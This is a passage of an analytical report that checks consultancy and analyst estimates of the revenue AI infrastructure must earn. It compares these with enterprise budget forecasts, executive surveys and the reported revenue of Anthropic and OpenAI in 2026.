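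BCG and Bain therefore disagree mostly about office work. In BCG's estimate, companies' spending on AI for their current operations covers most of the cost. Bain doubts that this spending can be enough. David Crawford, who chairs Bain's global technology practice, said in a statement that the economics of AI infrastructure "demand trillions in new revenue beyond productivity gains". Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) opens with the same argument. Like BCG, Bain advises companies on AI, and a large revenue gap gives clients a reason to pay for help with new products. Still, the $1.4 trillion ceiling is a bigger problem for BCG's estimate than the $6 trillion headline figure, because the ceiling doesn't depend on the 25% ratio.

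### How far Bain's estimate moved in a year

Bain had made a similar calculation twelve months earlier in *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025). It estimated that meeting demand in 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year, which it calculated corresponded to $2 trillion of yearly revenue. The ratio of capital spending to revenue is again 25%.

Bain considered a case in which companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud. They would also use AI to save about 20% of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and research, and spend those savings on new data centers. Bain estimated that the industry would still fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue it needed.

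| | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Target year | 2030 | 2031 |
| Yearly capital spending | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Revenue needed | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Revenue Bain could identify before turning to new markets | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion |
| Shortfall | $800 billion | $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion |

The requirement tripled because expected spending tripled. The shortfall grew to more than five times its earlier size because Bain found little additional revenue to offset the higher requirement. The two shortfalls aren't strictly comparable, because in 2025 Bain counted money that companies could free up, and in 2026 it counted what AI products might earn.

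More data centers don't explain the increase. In 2025, Bain already expected global computing demand to reach 200 gigawatts by 2030. Spending $500 billion a year for five years comes to $2.5 trillion, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Bain's 2026 figures work out to between $33 billion and $43 billion per gigawatt.

Bain may have left out part of the cost in 2025, or the $500 billion may have covered only some of the 200 gigawatts. Bain's accompanying press release, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), applies the budget test to companies in the United States, where half of the demand was expected. If the spending was also for the United States alone, it would come to $25 billion per gigawatt, which is closer but still low.

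BCG's $2.6 trillion is higher than Bain's September 2025 estimate but lower than the revised estimate Bain had made by the time BCG published. That single revision raised Bain's estimate of the revenue AI must earn by $4 trillion a year, which is more than BCG's entire total.

### Gartner's cumulative shortfall

Gartner (2026) instead adds up several years, estimating that AI data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on the money invested. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that Gartner expects the owners to receive no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

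Gartner's target seems stricter than BCG's because it appears to require owners to earn back everything by the end of 2030, including the cost of chips installed that year. Gartner expects capital spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, and adding 12% gives $8.4 trillion, very close to its requirement. Under BCG's five-year life, owners would have to recover only a fifth of a chip's cost by December 2030 if it started running that January.

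Spreading the costs over useful lives makes the shortfall much smaller. Gartner expects spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and close to $2 trillion in 2030. If spending rises steadily between those years, and equipment and buildings last as long as in the one-gigawatt example, owners would need roughly $5 trillion by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and a 12% return. The shortfall would then be about $1.4 trillion, which is still serious but less than a third of the headline shortfall. Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach the 12% return before the end of 2032.

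Gartner's model is more useful for estimating how much of customers' money reaches the data center, a question Estrada's account of BCG leaves open. Hong reports that Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030. This must be a yearly figure, because Gartner says at most 30% of such revenue will count toward the infrastructure, and 30% of $4.4 trillion is far less than the $3.6 trillion it expects owners to receive over the whole period.

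So Gartner forecasts much more spending on AI products than BCG says the industry needs, but still expects data center owners to fall short. The companies that sell applications, models and other services keep most of the money. The law firm in the earlier example paid $100 for its software, and the data center owner received $40 of that.

If only 30% of BCG's $2.6 trillion reached data center owners, they would receive $780 billion a year. At about $11 billion per gigawatt, that would support roughly 70 gigawatts, fewer than the 90 gigawatts of new AI capacity in the IEA's outlook. For BCG's total to be enough, either a larger share must reach data center owners or the industry must build less than the IEA expects. Hyperscalers can keep more of each dollar because they own data centers and also sell finished products, whereas neoclouds depend on what their customers pass on.

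Banks tend to sound less worried about returns, perhaps partly because of how they measure them. Bank of America's *Exploring real revenue in AI* notes that estimates imply lower returns on AI capacity than on earlier capital investment, but calls the expected returns "constructive" based on added EBITDA. EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, so it excludes the cost of chips wearing out. A gigawatt of AI capacity with $15 billion in revenue and $0.6 billion in electricity costs would have EBITDA of $14.4 billion, or 35% of what it cost to build. Subtracting $6.25 billion of depreciation lowers that to 20%, and subtracting the cost of developing models would lower it further.

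### Why the totals range so widely

All these calculations start from spending forecasts, which differ widely. Kobie reports that IDC expects $1.2 trillion of AI infrastructure spending by 2030, and notes that Gartner counts a wider range of equipment than IDC does. Revell (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050*, reports that PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, projects that yearly data center spending could rise to $1.8 trillion by 2050. Gartner expects the industry to pass that level about twenty years earlier.

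The table applies Bain's method to each forecast, at its own ratio of 25% and at 60%.

| Forecast of yearly spending | Amount | Revenue needed at 25% | Revenue needed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2030 | $1.2 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Bain, 2031 | $1.5 trillion | $6 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, 2030 | $1.58 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Gartner, 2030 | nearly $2 trillion | nearly $8 trillion | about $3.3 trillion |
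| PwC, 2050 | $1.8 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $3 trillion |

Estimates of the revenue AI must earn in 2030 or 2031 range from $2 trillion to nearly $8 trillion. BCG's $2.6 trillion falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this lends the estimate little support.

The forecasts also change quickly. *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in June JPMorgan raised its forecast of AI capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the extra $400 billion would build about 10 gigawatts. At BCG's rate, customers would need to pay another $150 billion a year for that capacity.

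None of those customers had agreed to spend more. A revenue requirement rises whenever builders plan to build more, but it would stay the same if half of the buyers cancelled their subscriptions. These models account for customers only in the separate estimates of what AI products will earn, such as Bain's $1.4 trillion ceiling for enterprises. Testing those estimates requires evidence of what companies have budgeted for AI and what they already spend.

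## Forecasts and surveys of company technology budgets

In BCG's illustrative scenario, companies reach $1.8 trillion a year by moving $857 billion from existing technology budgets and adding $937 billion of new money. Estrada reports that this would put their technology budgets roughly 13% above IDC's forecast and raise AI's share from 5% today to 25% in 2030.

### Two percentages that don't quite fit

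If $937 billion is 13% of IDC's forecast, the forecast must be about $7.2 trillion, and the enlarged budgets total about $8.1 trillion. AI spending of $1.8 trillion would be 22% of that, not 25%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because any increase that rounds to 13% gives a share between 21% and 23%. A 25% share would require budgets of about $7.2 trillion, which is IDC's forecast before companies add the $937 billion.

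BCG may have divided AI spending by IDC's forecast instead of by the enlarged budgets. That would reproduce both percentages and leave the dollar amounts unchanged.

Geography could also explain the mismatch between BCG's 13% and 25%. *Global ICT Spend to Reach $4 Trillion in 2026* (Minonne and Siviero, 2026) gives IDC's February forecast of spending on information and communications technology by organizations, not consumers. It grows from $4 trillion in 2026 to more than $6 trillion in 2029. At that pace it would reach about $6.9 trillion in 2030, and the $937 billion of new money would add just under 14%. But the forecast includes China, which accounts for about 9% of the spending and which BCG leaves out. Without China, the 2030 figure is about $6.3 trillion, the new money raises budgets by 15%, and AI's share is 25%. BCG's 13% therefore roughly fits a worldwide forecast, while its 25%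 fits one without China.

The 25% may instead include AI products that companies already buy. A quarter of $8.1 trillion is about $240 billion more than the sum of the scenario's two parts, which is close to the $200 billion that makes up 5% of today's $4 trillion. If so, companies would be paying more in 2030 than BCG says the industry needs from them.

The amount of AI spending already included in IDC's forecast matters more. *The AI Supercycle*, an April presentation by IDC's chief research officer (Whalen, 2026), puts enterprise AI spending at $400 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2029. At the same growth rate, it would reach about $1.4 trillion in 2030. If BCG counts AI spending the way IDC does, companies would need to spend only about $440 billion more than IDC expects, less than half of the $937 billion.

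BCG's 5% share implies about $200 billion of AI spending today, half of IDC's $400 billion, so BCG probably uses a narrower definition. If half of IDC's 2030 amount also falls outside BCG's definition, the gap is about $1.1 trillion. Estrada doesn't say which items BCG counts or which edition of IDC's forecast BCG started from.

The required growth rate depends on the same definition. Reaching $1.8 trillion in four years requires growth of about 73% a year if the starting point is $200 billion. If it is $400 billion, the required rate is about 46%, compared with the 36% IDC expects through 2029.

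### How other forecasts compare

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects slower growth than IDC. Its *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026) projects that worldwide enterprise spending on AI will rise from $340 billion in 2025 to around $3 trillion by 2035, growing more than 30% a year through 2028. If spending rises smoothly between those points, it will be roughly $1.1 trillion in 2030 and reach $1.8 trillion in 2032 or 2033.

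| Estimate | Buyers covered | Yearly AI spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| BCG's requirement | Enterprises outside China | $1.8 trillion |
| Whalen, extended by one year | Enterprises worldwide | about $1.4 trillion |
| Oxford Economics, read off a smooth path | Enterprises worldwide | about $1.1 trillion |

Both forecasts include China, so the comparable amounts are somewhat lower. They are close to Bain's range of $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion for existing enterprise uses in 2031. The three firms define AI spending differently, but all their estimates fall several hundred billion dollars a year short of what BCG says companies must spend.

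A second Oxford Economics briefing, *US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026), puts American enterprise spending on AI at over $1.75 trillion by 2030. That would nearly meet BCG's requirement without any other country, but the date is probably a mistake for 2035. The worldwide briefing, published two weeks later, gives the United States about 49% of the 2035 total, or roughly $1.5 trillion. Reaching $1.75 trillion by 2030 from the $230 billion that the American briefing gives for today would also take growth of at least 50% a year, while the briefing describes growth "above 30%".

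Forecasts of AI's share of budgets are harder to compare than forecasts in dollars. Oxford Economics puts the share at under 4% today, close to BCG's 5%. But $340 billion is under 4% only if total technology spending exceeds $8.5 trillion, more than twice IDC's figure. Forrester (2026), another research firm, predicts that AI will take 20% of business technology spending as early as 2027. *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend* (Gibson, 2026) reports Forrester's forecast of $6.1 trillion in global technology spending that year. If the 20% applies to that total, AI spending would be about $1.2 trillion. A 20% share would bring companies most of the way to BCG's 25% three years early, but only because Forrester defines AI spending much more broadly.

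Europe's figures are more encouraging for BCG. IDC forecasts that European organizations will spend nearly $470 billion on AI in 2030 (Zorz, 2026, *European AI spending is on track to reach nearly $470 billion*). Western Europe accounts for about a quarter of technology spending outside China, so its share of the $1.8 trillion would be about $450 billion, which the forecast would cover. However, this comparison makes BCG's requirement look easier to meet than it is, because IDC's total includes infrastructure. For example, software and information services companies, Europe's second-largest spenders on AI, put more than half of that money into the cloud capacity that their products run on.

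Forecasters have also tended to raise their forecasts. IDC (2025) expected $1.3 trillion of AI spending in 2029, counting all buyers. By March 2026, the comparable figure in Whalen's presentation was $2.1 trillion. The two figures come from different IDC products, so part of the increase may reflect a change in coverage. Still, another revision of that size would make $1.8 trillion from enterprises attainable, provided that the added spending came from customers and not from builders.

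### Why Gartner's $2.7 trillion doesn't meet the requirement

Gartner's forecast for 2026 exceeds BCG's total largely because it includes the industry's own spending. *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the breakdown that Gartner published in November.

| Type of AI spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $1,563 billion | $2,397 billion |
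| Services | $576 billion | $746 billion |
| Software | $458 billion | $649 billion |
| Security | $51 billion | $86 billion |
| Agents and assistants | $30 billion | $67 billion |
| Generative AI models | $28 billion | $51 billion |
| Data and development platforms | $39 billion | $53 billion |
| Total | $2,746 billion | $4,050 billion |

Infrastructure is 57% of the total in 2026 and 59% in 2027. Gartner attributes the growth in servers to hyperscalers and neoclouds, and to higher prices.

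Gartner has also raised its server forecast sharply. Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports that Gartner's July forecast had spending on AI servers reaching $982 billion by 2030. In the November forecast, it reaches $957 billion in 2027. Part of the increase is inflation, because memory chip prices have more than doubled in a year and builders pay more for the same computing.

Gartner also counts some equipment twice. Software Strategies Blog notes that the forecast covers the whole supply chain, so it counts both a chip and the server that contains it. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) uses a narrower count and forecasts $497 billion of AI infrastructure spending for 2026, nearly all of it on servers. Gartner's figure for AI servers is similar, at $528 billion, but its infrastructure total is about $1 trillion higher than IDC's, and double counting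 could explain part of that gap.

Excluding infrastructure, Gartner's total is still $1.18 trillion in 2026 and $1.65 trillion in 2027. The two firms can't be measuring the same thing, even though the 2027 figure almost reaches BCG's enterprise requirement, because $1.18 trillion is about six times what BCG's 5% share implies companies spend on AI today. Nearly half of Gartner's amount is services, such as consulting and integration, where much of the money pays people. Its software figure seems to include existing products with added AI features, many of which customers would have bought anyway. If at most 30% of this spending counted toward infrastructure, Gartner's own limit for AI products in 2030, data centers would receive at most about $355 billion in 2026.

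### What companies would cut

Companies would have to move $857 billion from other technology to AI by 2030. Starting from nothing this year, they would have to shift about $214 billion more each year. The total is about 12% of the $7.2 trillion that BCG's figures imply for IDC's forecast. The share could be higher for ordinary companies because IDC's total includes software and information services companies, which are among the largest spenders and may be using some of that money to buy AI servers. A hyperscaler can't pay for its data centers by moving its server budget to AI products that run on those same servers.

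Some evidence suggests that companies are willing to cut other spending to pay for AI, though it is less clear what they can cut. Carla La Croce, a research manager at IDC, told Zorz that AI is the investment European organizations "protect first when cutting elsewhere".

Software licenses are an obvious place to find money for AI, since a company whose AI agents update customer records may need fewer employees with logins to the sales system. Whalen expects traditional subscription software to fall below 1% of the value of business applications by 2031. But total software spending is rising. Gibson (2026), in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*, reports Gartner's forecast that it will grow by $215 billion, or 14.6%, in 2027. Gartner expects AI software to grow by $191 billion and spending on other software to barely change, so software as a whole would free up no money.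 Hale (2026), in *Experts warn software budgets could be set to soar*, also says AI bills are pushing software budgets up.

The apparent shift in budgets toward AI may be closer to relabeling. If a vendor adds an AI assistant to its accounting software and raises the price from $100 to $120, a forecast can move the whole $120 from "software" to "AI", even though the customer spends only $20 more and cuts nothing else. How much of that money goes to data centers depends on how heavily people use the assistant, not on how the forecaster classifies the sale.

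Forecasts for outsourced services give better evidence of displacement. Gartner expects spending on all technology services to grow by $76 billion in 2027, and spending on AI services to grow by $170 billion. If Gartner defines services the same way in both forecasts, spending on services that don't involve AI must fall by $94 billion, or nearly 10%. That is a little under half the yearly shift BCG's scenario needs. But customers would be moving this money from one kind of consulting to another, perhaps at the same firm. The shift helps pay for data centers only if the AI projects use more computing and fewer people than the work they replace.

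Companies have already freed some money for AI by spending less on other hardware, although part of that spending was only postponed. IDC found that companies put off buying new storage equipment for the past one to two years so that they could buy AI servers, and says they can't wait any longer. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure Market Grew 60% in 2025* reports a more lasting shift. Intersect360, a research firm that surveys budgets, finds that AI hardware is steadily taking share from ordinary data center equipment. However, it expects the enterprise AI hardware market outside the hyperscalers to grow only from $71.6 billion in 2025 to a little over $130 billion in 2030, which is small compared with $857 billion.

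The AI build-out is also making ordinary hardware more expensive. Whalen's figures show the average price of a personal computer rising by 18% between 2025 and 2027 while the number sold falls by 12%, so buyers as a group would spend about 4% more for fewer machines. Companies that hoped to pay for AI by buying fewer laptops may therefore save nothing.

### Payroll as a source of money

Total wages are much larger than technology budgets. Workers receive roughly half of world output, or about $60 trillion a year, so the scenario's $937 billion of new money is less than 2% of what they earn. An AI system that does the work of a customer service team is also a more direct substitute for spending on the team's salaries than for spending on the company's software.

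BCG reported in January 2026 that companies planning to double their AI spending were drawing on "budgets beyond the tech pool", but it didn't say how much came from wages.

Whalen compares AI spending with labor in the United States and expects the ratio to roughly double in every type of work by 2029.

| Type of work | AI spending relative to labor, 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 19% | 40% |
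| Software development and IT operations | 14% | 32% |
| Business operations | 11% | 24% |
| Sales and marketing | 11% | 24% |
| Other | 10% | 22% |

The ratios are hard to believe if "labor" means total pay. Americans earn more than $11 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so even the lowest ratio, 10%, would put US AI spending above $1.1 trillion. IDC puts worldwide AI spending, including infrastructure, at $940 billion in 2026. Whalen must be using a narrower measure of labor or a broader measure of AI. The ratios are more useful for showing where IDC expects AI to take on the most work, which is customer service, followed by software.

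Saving employees' time doesn't by itself free up money to pay for AI. If AI saves every accountant two hours a week, the company still pays the same salaries. The time saved becomes money only when the company cuts jobs, leaves vacancies unfilled or grows without hiring. At an average cost of $60,000 per job, $937 billion equals the pay of about 15.6 million people, and companies would spend that entire saving on AI. To keep half of the saving, they would need to do without about 31 million jobs. Higher revenue could cover some of the cost, but that money would come from customers rather than payroll.

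Outsourcing contracts are probably the easiest labor spending for companies to redirect to AI, because they largely cover another company's wages. A bank can let a call center contract expire without dismissing any of its own staff. Some of the services spending that companies cut in BCG's reallocation would therefore also be labor spending, and an analyst who added services cuts to payroll savings could count the same money twice.

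Labor savings may not be enough. Bain (2025) calculated a yearly shortfall of $800 billion even after counting savings from sales, marketing, customer support and research.

### What executives say they will spend

For its January 2026 survey, BCG questioned 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, in 16 markets and nine industries. Companies planned to double their AI spending in 2026, to about 1.7% of revenue. Technology companies planned to spend 2.1%, financial institutions 2%, and industrial and real estate companies 0.8%.

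Companies spending 1.7% of revenue on AI, the survey's average, would need combined revenue of $106 trillion for that spending to reach $1.8 trillion. The world's 500 largest companies take in a little over $40 trillion, so many smaller companies would also have to spend 1.7%, as would companies in industries that now plan to spend half as much.

The figure of 1.7% of revenue also doesn't fit BCG's statement that AI is 5% of technology budgets today. Both can be true only if technology budgets are about a third of revenue, but at most companies they are a few percent. The surveyed companies may be ahead of others, but not by enough to explain this. More likely, their AI budgets include a lot of money that never goes to AI sellers and so doesn't pay for chips. Companies whose chief executives BCG considers most committed to AI spend 60% of their AI budgets on retraining staff, and the others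 spend about a quarter.

In the headlines of its press release, BCG says that 94% of companies will keep investing even without immediate returns. According to the text, the answer came from chief executives, who said they would invest at current or higher levels even if AI didn't pay off in the next year. That would include a company that held its spending flat for a year, but BCG's estimate requires spending to multiply. The answer still suggests that few large buyers will abandon AI after one disappointing year.

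About three-quarters of chief executives in India and Greater China expected AI to pay off, compared with 61% in Europe, 52% in the United States and 44% in the United Kingdom. The lower US confidence matters because Oxford Economics estimates that the United States accounted for 58% of enterprise AI spending in 2025, and BCG's requirement excludes China. Western chief executives were also more likely to say they were investing to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure to invest.

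Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, asked about AI use rather than cost in its AI infrastructure survey. It found that 30% of respondents were using more than 10 billion tokens a month in 2026, and that 61% expected to by 2028. Deloitte describes this as a rough doubling of token use in about two years, but the figures measure the share of respondents above a threshold, so total use could grow by more or less than that. Deloitte also expects the group using more than 100 billion tokens a month to triple.

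Even heavy use can mean modest bills. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens a month cost $360,000 a year, and 100 billion cost $3.6 million. At that price, half a million companies would each have to use 100 billion tokens a month to generate $1.8 trillion a year. If use doubles in two years while the price per token halves, spending stays the same.

In BCG's survey, 72% of chief executives said they were their company's main decision maker on AI, and half believed their job depended on getting it right. They have the authority to carry out their plans, but they also have reason to sound committed in a survey, because admitting doubts would be awkward. In May, John-David Lovelock of Gartner (2026) said that enterprises "have yet to really flex their spending potential" and were favoring small efficiency projects over disruptive change. He expected this to shift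 during 2026.

Plans can also miss because buyers no longer know in advance what AI will cost. Belt and Thomas note that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have moved business customers from flat subscriptions to metered pricing, and they expect surge pricing at busy times to come next. A company that approved a fixed sum in January can overspend if its employees use AI more than expected, or underspend if it limits their use to avoid that. IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) reports that enterprises are asking their suppliers for help managing costs and tracking usage. Hale's *AI isn't having much of an effect on company profits* (October 2026) described AI budgets as under pressure. Forrester predicts that rising costs will force leaders of consumer businesses to scale back a third of their AI initiatives in 2027.

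## What AI sellers now earn and what buyers pay

Sellers' accounts show what customers have paid for AI, rather than what companies tell surveys they plan to spend. Those accounts became much more useful in October 2026, when Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public in the United States. An amendment on November 2 added results through September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion for July through September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

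OpenAI is still private, but it told investors on November 10 that its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table takes Anthropic's quarterly figures from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, which draws on the S-1. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is calculated from the 17% second-quarter growth that 孙 (2026) reports in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*.

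| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

At the third-quarter pace, the two labs would take in $108 billion a year from companies and consumers combined.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue grew 20%, and that each now supplies about half of the total. Combined with the reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, these statements imply that enterprises supplied about $2.5 billion that quarter and consumers about $4.2 billion.

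Anthropic sells mostly to organizations. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each paying at least $100,000, accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the past twelve months. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who must include many individuals as well as small firms. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put the enterprise share of revenue at 80% in June, and Sacra's later figures are consistent with that.

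BCG's consumer target of $366 billion also looks distant. OpenAI earns about $5 billion a quarter from consumers and has roughly 100 million paying users, so each brings in about $200 a year, including a small amount from advertising. At that rate, reaching the target would take 1.8 billion paying users. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 孙 reports only about 8.5% of them pay.

### Run rates and order backlogs

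Recognized revenue is what a company has earned under accounting rules by delivering a service. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, more than twice the $35 billion in revenue the company recognized over the twelve months through September.

IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion, but that is probably a run rate from the end of the year. The company's audited revenue was $13.07 billion, according to capefearadvisors' newsletter series *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites accounts verified by the Financial Times. Using the $20 billion as the starting point would understate OpenAI's growth since then.

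Companies also define run rates differently. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some annualize new orders (bookings) instead of revenue. The gap between Anthropic's run rate and its revenue was small, at least in the spring. Fortune (2026) reports that the run rate passed $47 billion in May, the middle of the second quarter, and that quarter's revenue annualizes to $46 billion. Before the S-1 became public, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) predicted that the gap between run rate and audited revenue would be the filing's most discussed line.

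A backlog is money that customers have agreed to pay for services the seller hasn't delivered yet. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 73% in a year to $677 billion (Xinhua, *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct*, 2026). That is almost two years of Microsoft's entire revenue, but much of it doesn't come from final customers. IDC reports that Microsoft's management attributed about 45% of the backlog to OpenAI when the total was a little over $600 billion. OpenAI will have to get that money from its own customers or investors.

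A signed contract also doesn't show that the buyer will keep finding the service worth its price. In a 2026 guest column for SiliconANGLE, *The AI boom's missing balance-sheet question*, Neil Osnato distinguishes whether a contract is enforceable from whether the customer will use the capacity profitably and renew.

Anthropic's backlog of customer commitments was $13.8 billion at the end of September, only about eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Most customers pay for what they use and could stop at short notice, while Anthropic has signed computing contracts and leases that run for many years.

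### What companies pay for AI now

The labs' revenue is a good starting point for estimating end-market spending because it excludes what they pay to clouds and chipmakers. If organizations account for 80% of Anthropic's revenue and half of OpenAI's, they were paying the two labs at an annual rate of about $74 billion in the third quarter.

That amount needs two adjustments. Some of the labs' customers are software companies that charge their own users more than they pay the lab. Suppose these companies account for half of the labs' enterprise sales and keep 40 cents of every dollar they collect, like the software company in the law firm example. Final customers would then pay about $25 billion more, or roughly $100 billion in total. If the software companies are using investors' money to sell at cost, this adjustment is unnecessary.

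凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts the full amount of sales made by its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels. If a bank pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 and OpenAI's records $80. Anthropic's method better measures what customers pay, but adding the cloud company's revenue to it counts some of the money twice.

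Friar expects sales through outside cloud companies to help OpenAI a great deal in 2027, now that its contract with Microsoft no longer restricts it (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). If these sales grow and OpenAI keeps its accounting method, its reported revenue will fall further below what its customers spend.

The $100 billion omits AI products that hyperscalers sell under their own names. Microsoft doesn't report its AI revenue separately in its quarterly results, but revenue from its cloud platform, Azure, grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, an annualized increase of about $43 billion. Even if that whole increase came from AI sold to outside companies, and Amazon and Google had each added the same amount, enterprise spending would be only about $230 billion. The true figure must be lower, because Azure's growth includes ordinary computing and OpenAI's payments for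 its use of Azure.

Companies outside China probably pay between $100 billion and $230 billion a year for AI. BCG's figure of 5% of technology budgets implies $200 billion, which is toward the top of that range. Consumers pay the AI labs at least another $34 billion, which brings total current spending to roughly 5% to 10% of the $2.6 trillion.

### How fast spending would have to grow

The labs' sales give two starting points for the growth calculation, both lower than BCG's and IDC's figures. The table again assumes four years of growth, from 2026 to 2030.

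| Enterprise spending now | What the figure covers | Growth needed per year | Growth needed per quarter | Average amount added each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | Sales by Anthropic and OpenAI | 121% | 22% | $431 billion |
| $100 billion | The same, plus software companies' share | 106% | 20% | $425 billion |
| $200 billion | BCG's 5% of technology budgets | 73% | 15% | $400 billion |
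| $400 billion | IDC's broader count | 46% | 10% | $350 billion |

The labs' combined revenue is growing much faster than any of these rates. It rose 48% from the second quarter to the third, when it was about five times its level a year earlier. Growth could slow a great deal and still be sufficient. Spending would rise from $75 billion to $1.8 trillion in four years if it grew by 300% in the first year and the growth rate then halved every year, to 150%, 75% and 37.5%.

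However, Anthropic's growth is already slowing faster than that. Its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Sacra estimates that its run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or 17% to 23% a quarter, depending on when in July the first estimate falls. The lowest starting figure requires growth of 22% a quarter for four years. Sacra's run rates are estimates, and one slower period could reflect a shortage of computing capacity instead of weaker demand, but they put growth much closer to the required rate than the year-on-year comparison suggests.

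The required growth is harder to match in dollars than in percentage terms. Over the past year, the two labs' combined annualized revenue, including what consumers paid, rose by about $87 billion. Companies alone would have to add an average of $350 billion to $431 billion every year through 2030, four to five times as much. The starting figure barely affects this comparison, because even $400 billion is small next to $1.8 trillion.

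OpenAI's third quarter is the best evidence that such growth is possible, since its enterprise revenue doubled in three months. Some of the increase may be business taken from Anthropic, which would not raise the industry's total revenue. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts, and Sacra notes that many companies use both labs and move work between them as new models appear.

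### When a supplier invests in its customer

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a company that then buys the supplier's products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue even though no final customer has paid anything. The sale is real, but outsiders can learn very little from it about demand for AI.

Microsoft, for example, has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI while serving as its main cloud provider, according to IDC. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and capefearadvisors reports that close to half of that went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft around $16 billion in a year when its own customers paid it $13 billion. Even if all of that revenue had gone to Microsoft, OpenAI would have needed investors' money to cover the rest.

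OpenAI paid Microsoft more in that one year than the $13 billion figure for Microsoft's total investment, so other investors must have supplied much of the money, and Microsoft was not simply buying its own revenue. That is a reasonable defense of Microsoft's accounts, but it doesn't make the payments evidence of demand from end customers, because investors expect to get their money back from future customers.

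Microsoft cites use by ordinary companies as evidence of demand outside this loop. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that AI agents create "business-funded demand, with spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver". *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying by use for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew by more than 75% in the quarter. Use of paid AI credits on GitHub, its site for programmers, more than doubled. These figures are the right kind of evidence, but growth rates without dollar amounts don't show how much of Azure's revenue comes from such customers.

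Eric Newmark, who wrote IDC's analysis, doubts that outsiders can identify circular revenue, because none of the companies has a reason to report it separately. He suggests watching sales of business software, which companies buy with their own budgets. The $100 billion estimate also avoids most of the problem by starting with the labs' customers, which leaves out everything the labs pay their suppliers.

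Anthropic has similar ties to its suppliers. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest $26 billion in its share sale, and Anthropic uses computing from Google, Nvidia and AMD. But its customers currently pay enough to cover its spending on computing and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times that spending, and operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months. The new investment matters more for paying for the computing capacity Anthropic has promised to buy.

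### What metered pricing did to company bills

Until early 2026, many companies paid a flat monthly price for each employee who used AI. When computing ran short, sellers slowed the service or limited how much each person could use, but the bill stayed the same. Belt and Thomas report that this changed within a few weeks. Windsurf, a coding tool, introduced strict weekly limits in March. In April, OpenAI began charging by the token for its coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic started moving enterprise customers to a $20 monthly fee per user plus a charge for every token. Anthropic explicitly linked the change to the shortage of computing.

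Metering makes the bill depend on a few heavy users. At Anthropic's current team prices, a team of 100 people in which ten run coding agents all day would pay $2,800 a month for 90 standard subscriptions at $20 and ten premium ones at $100.

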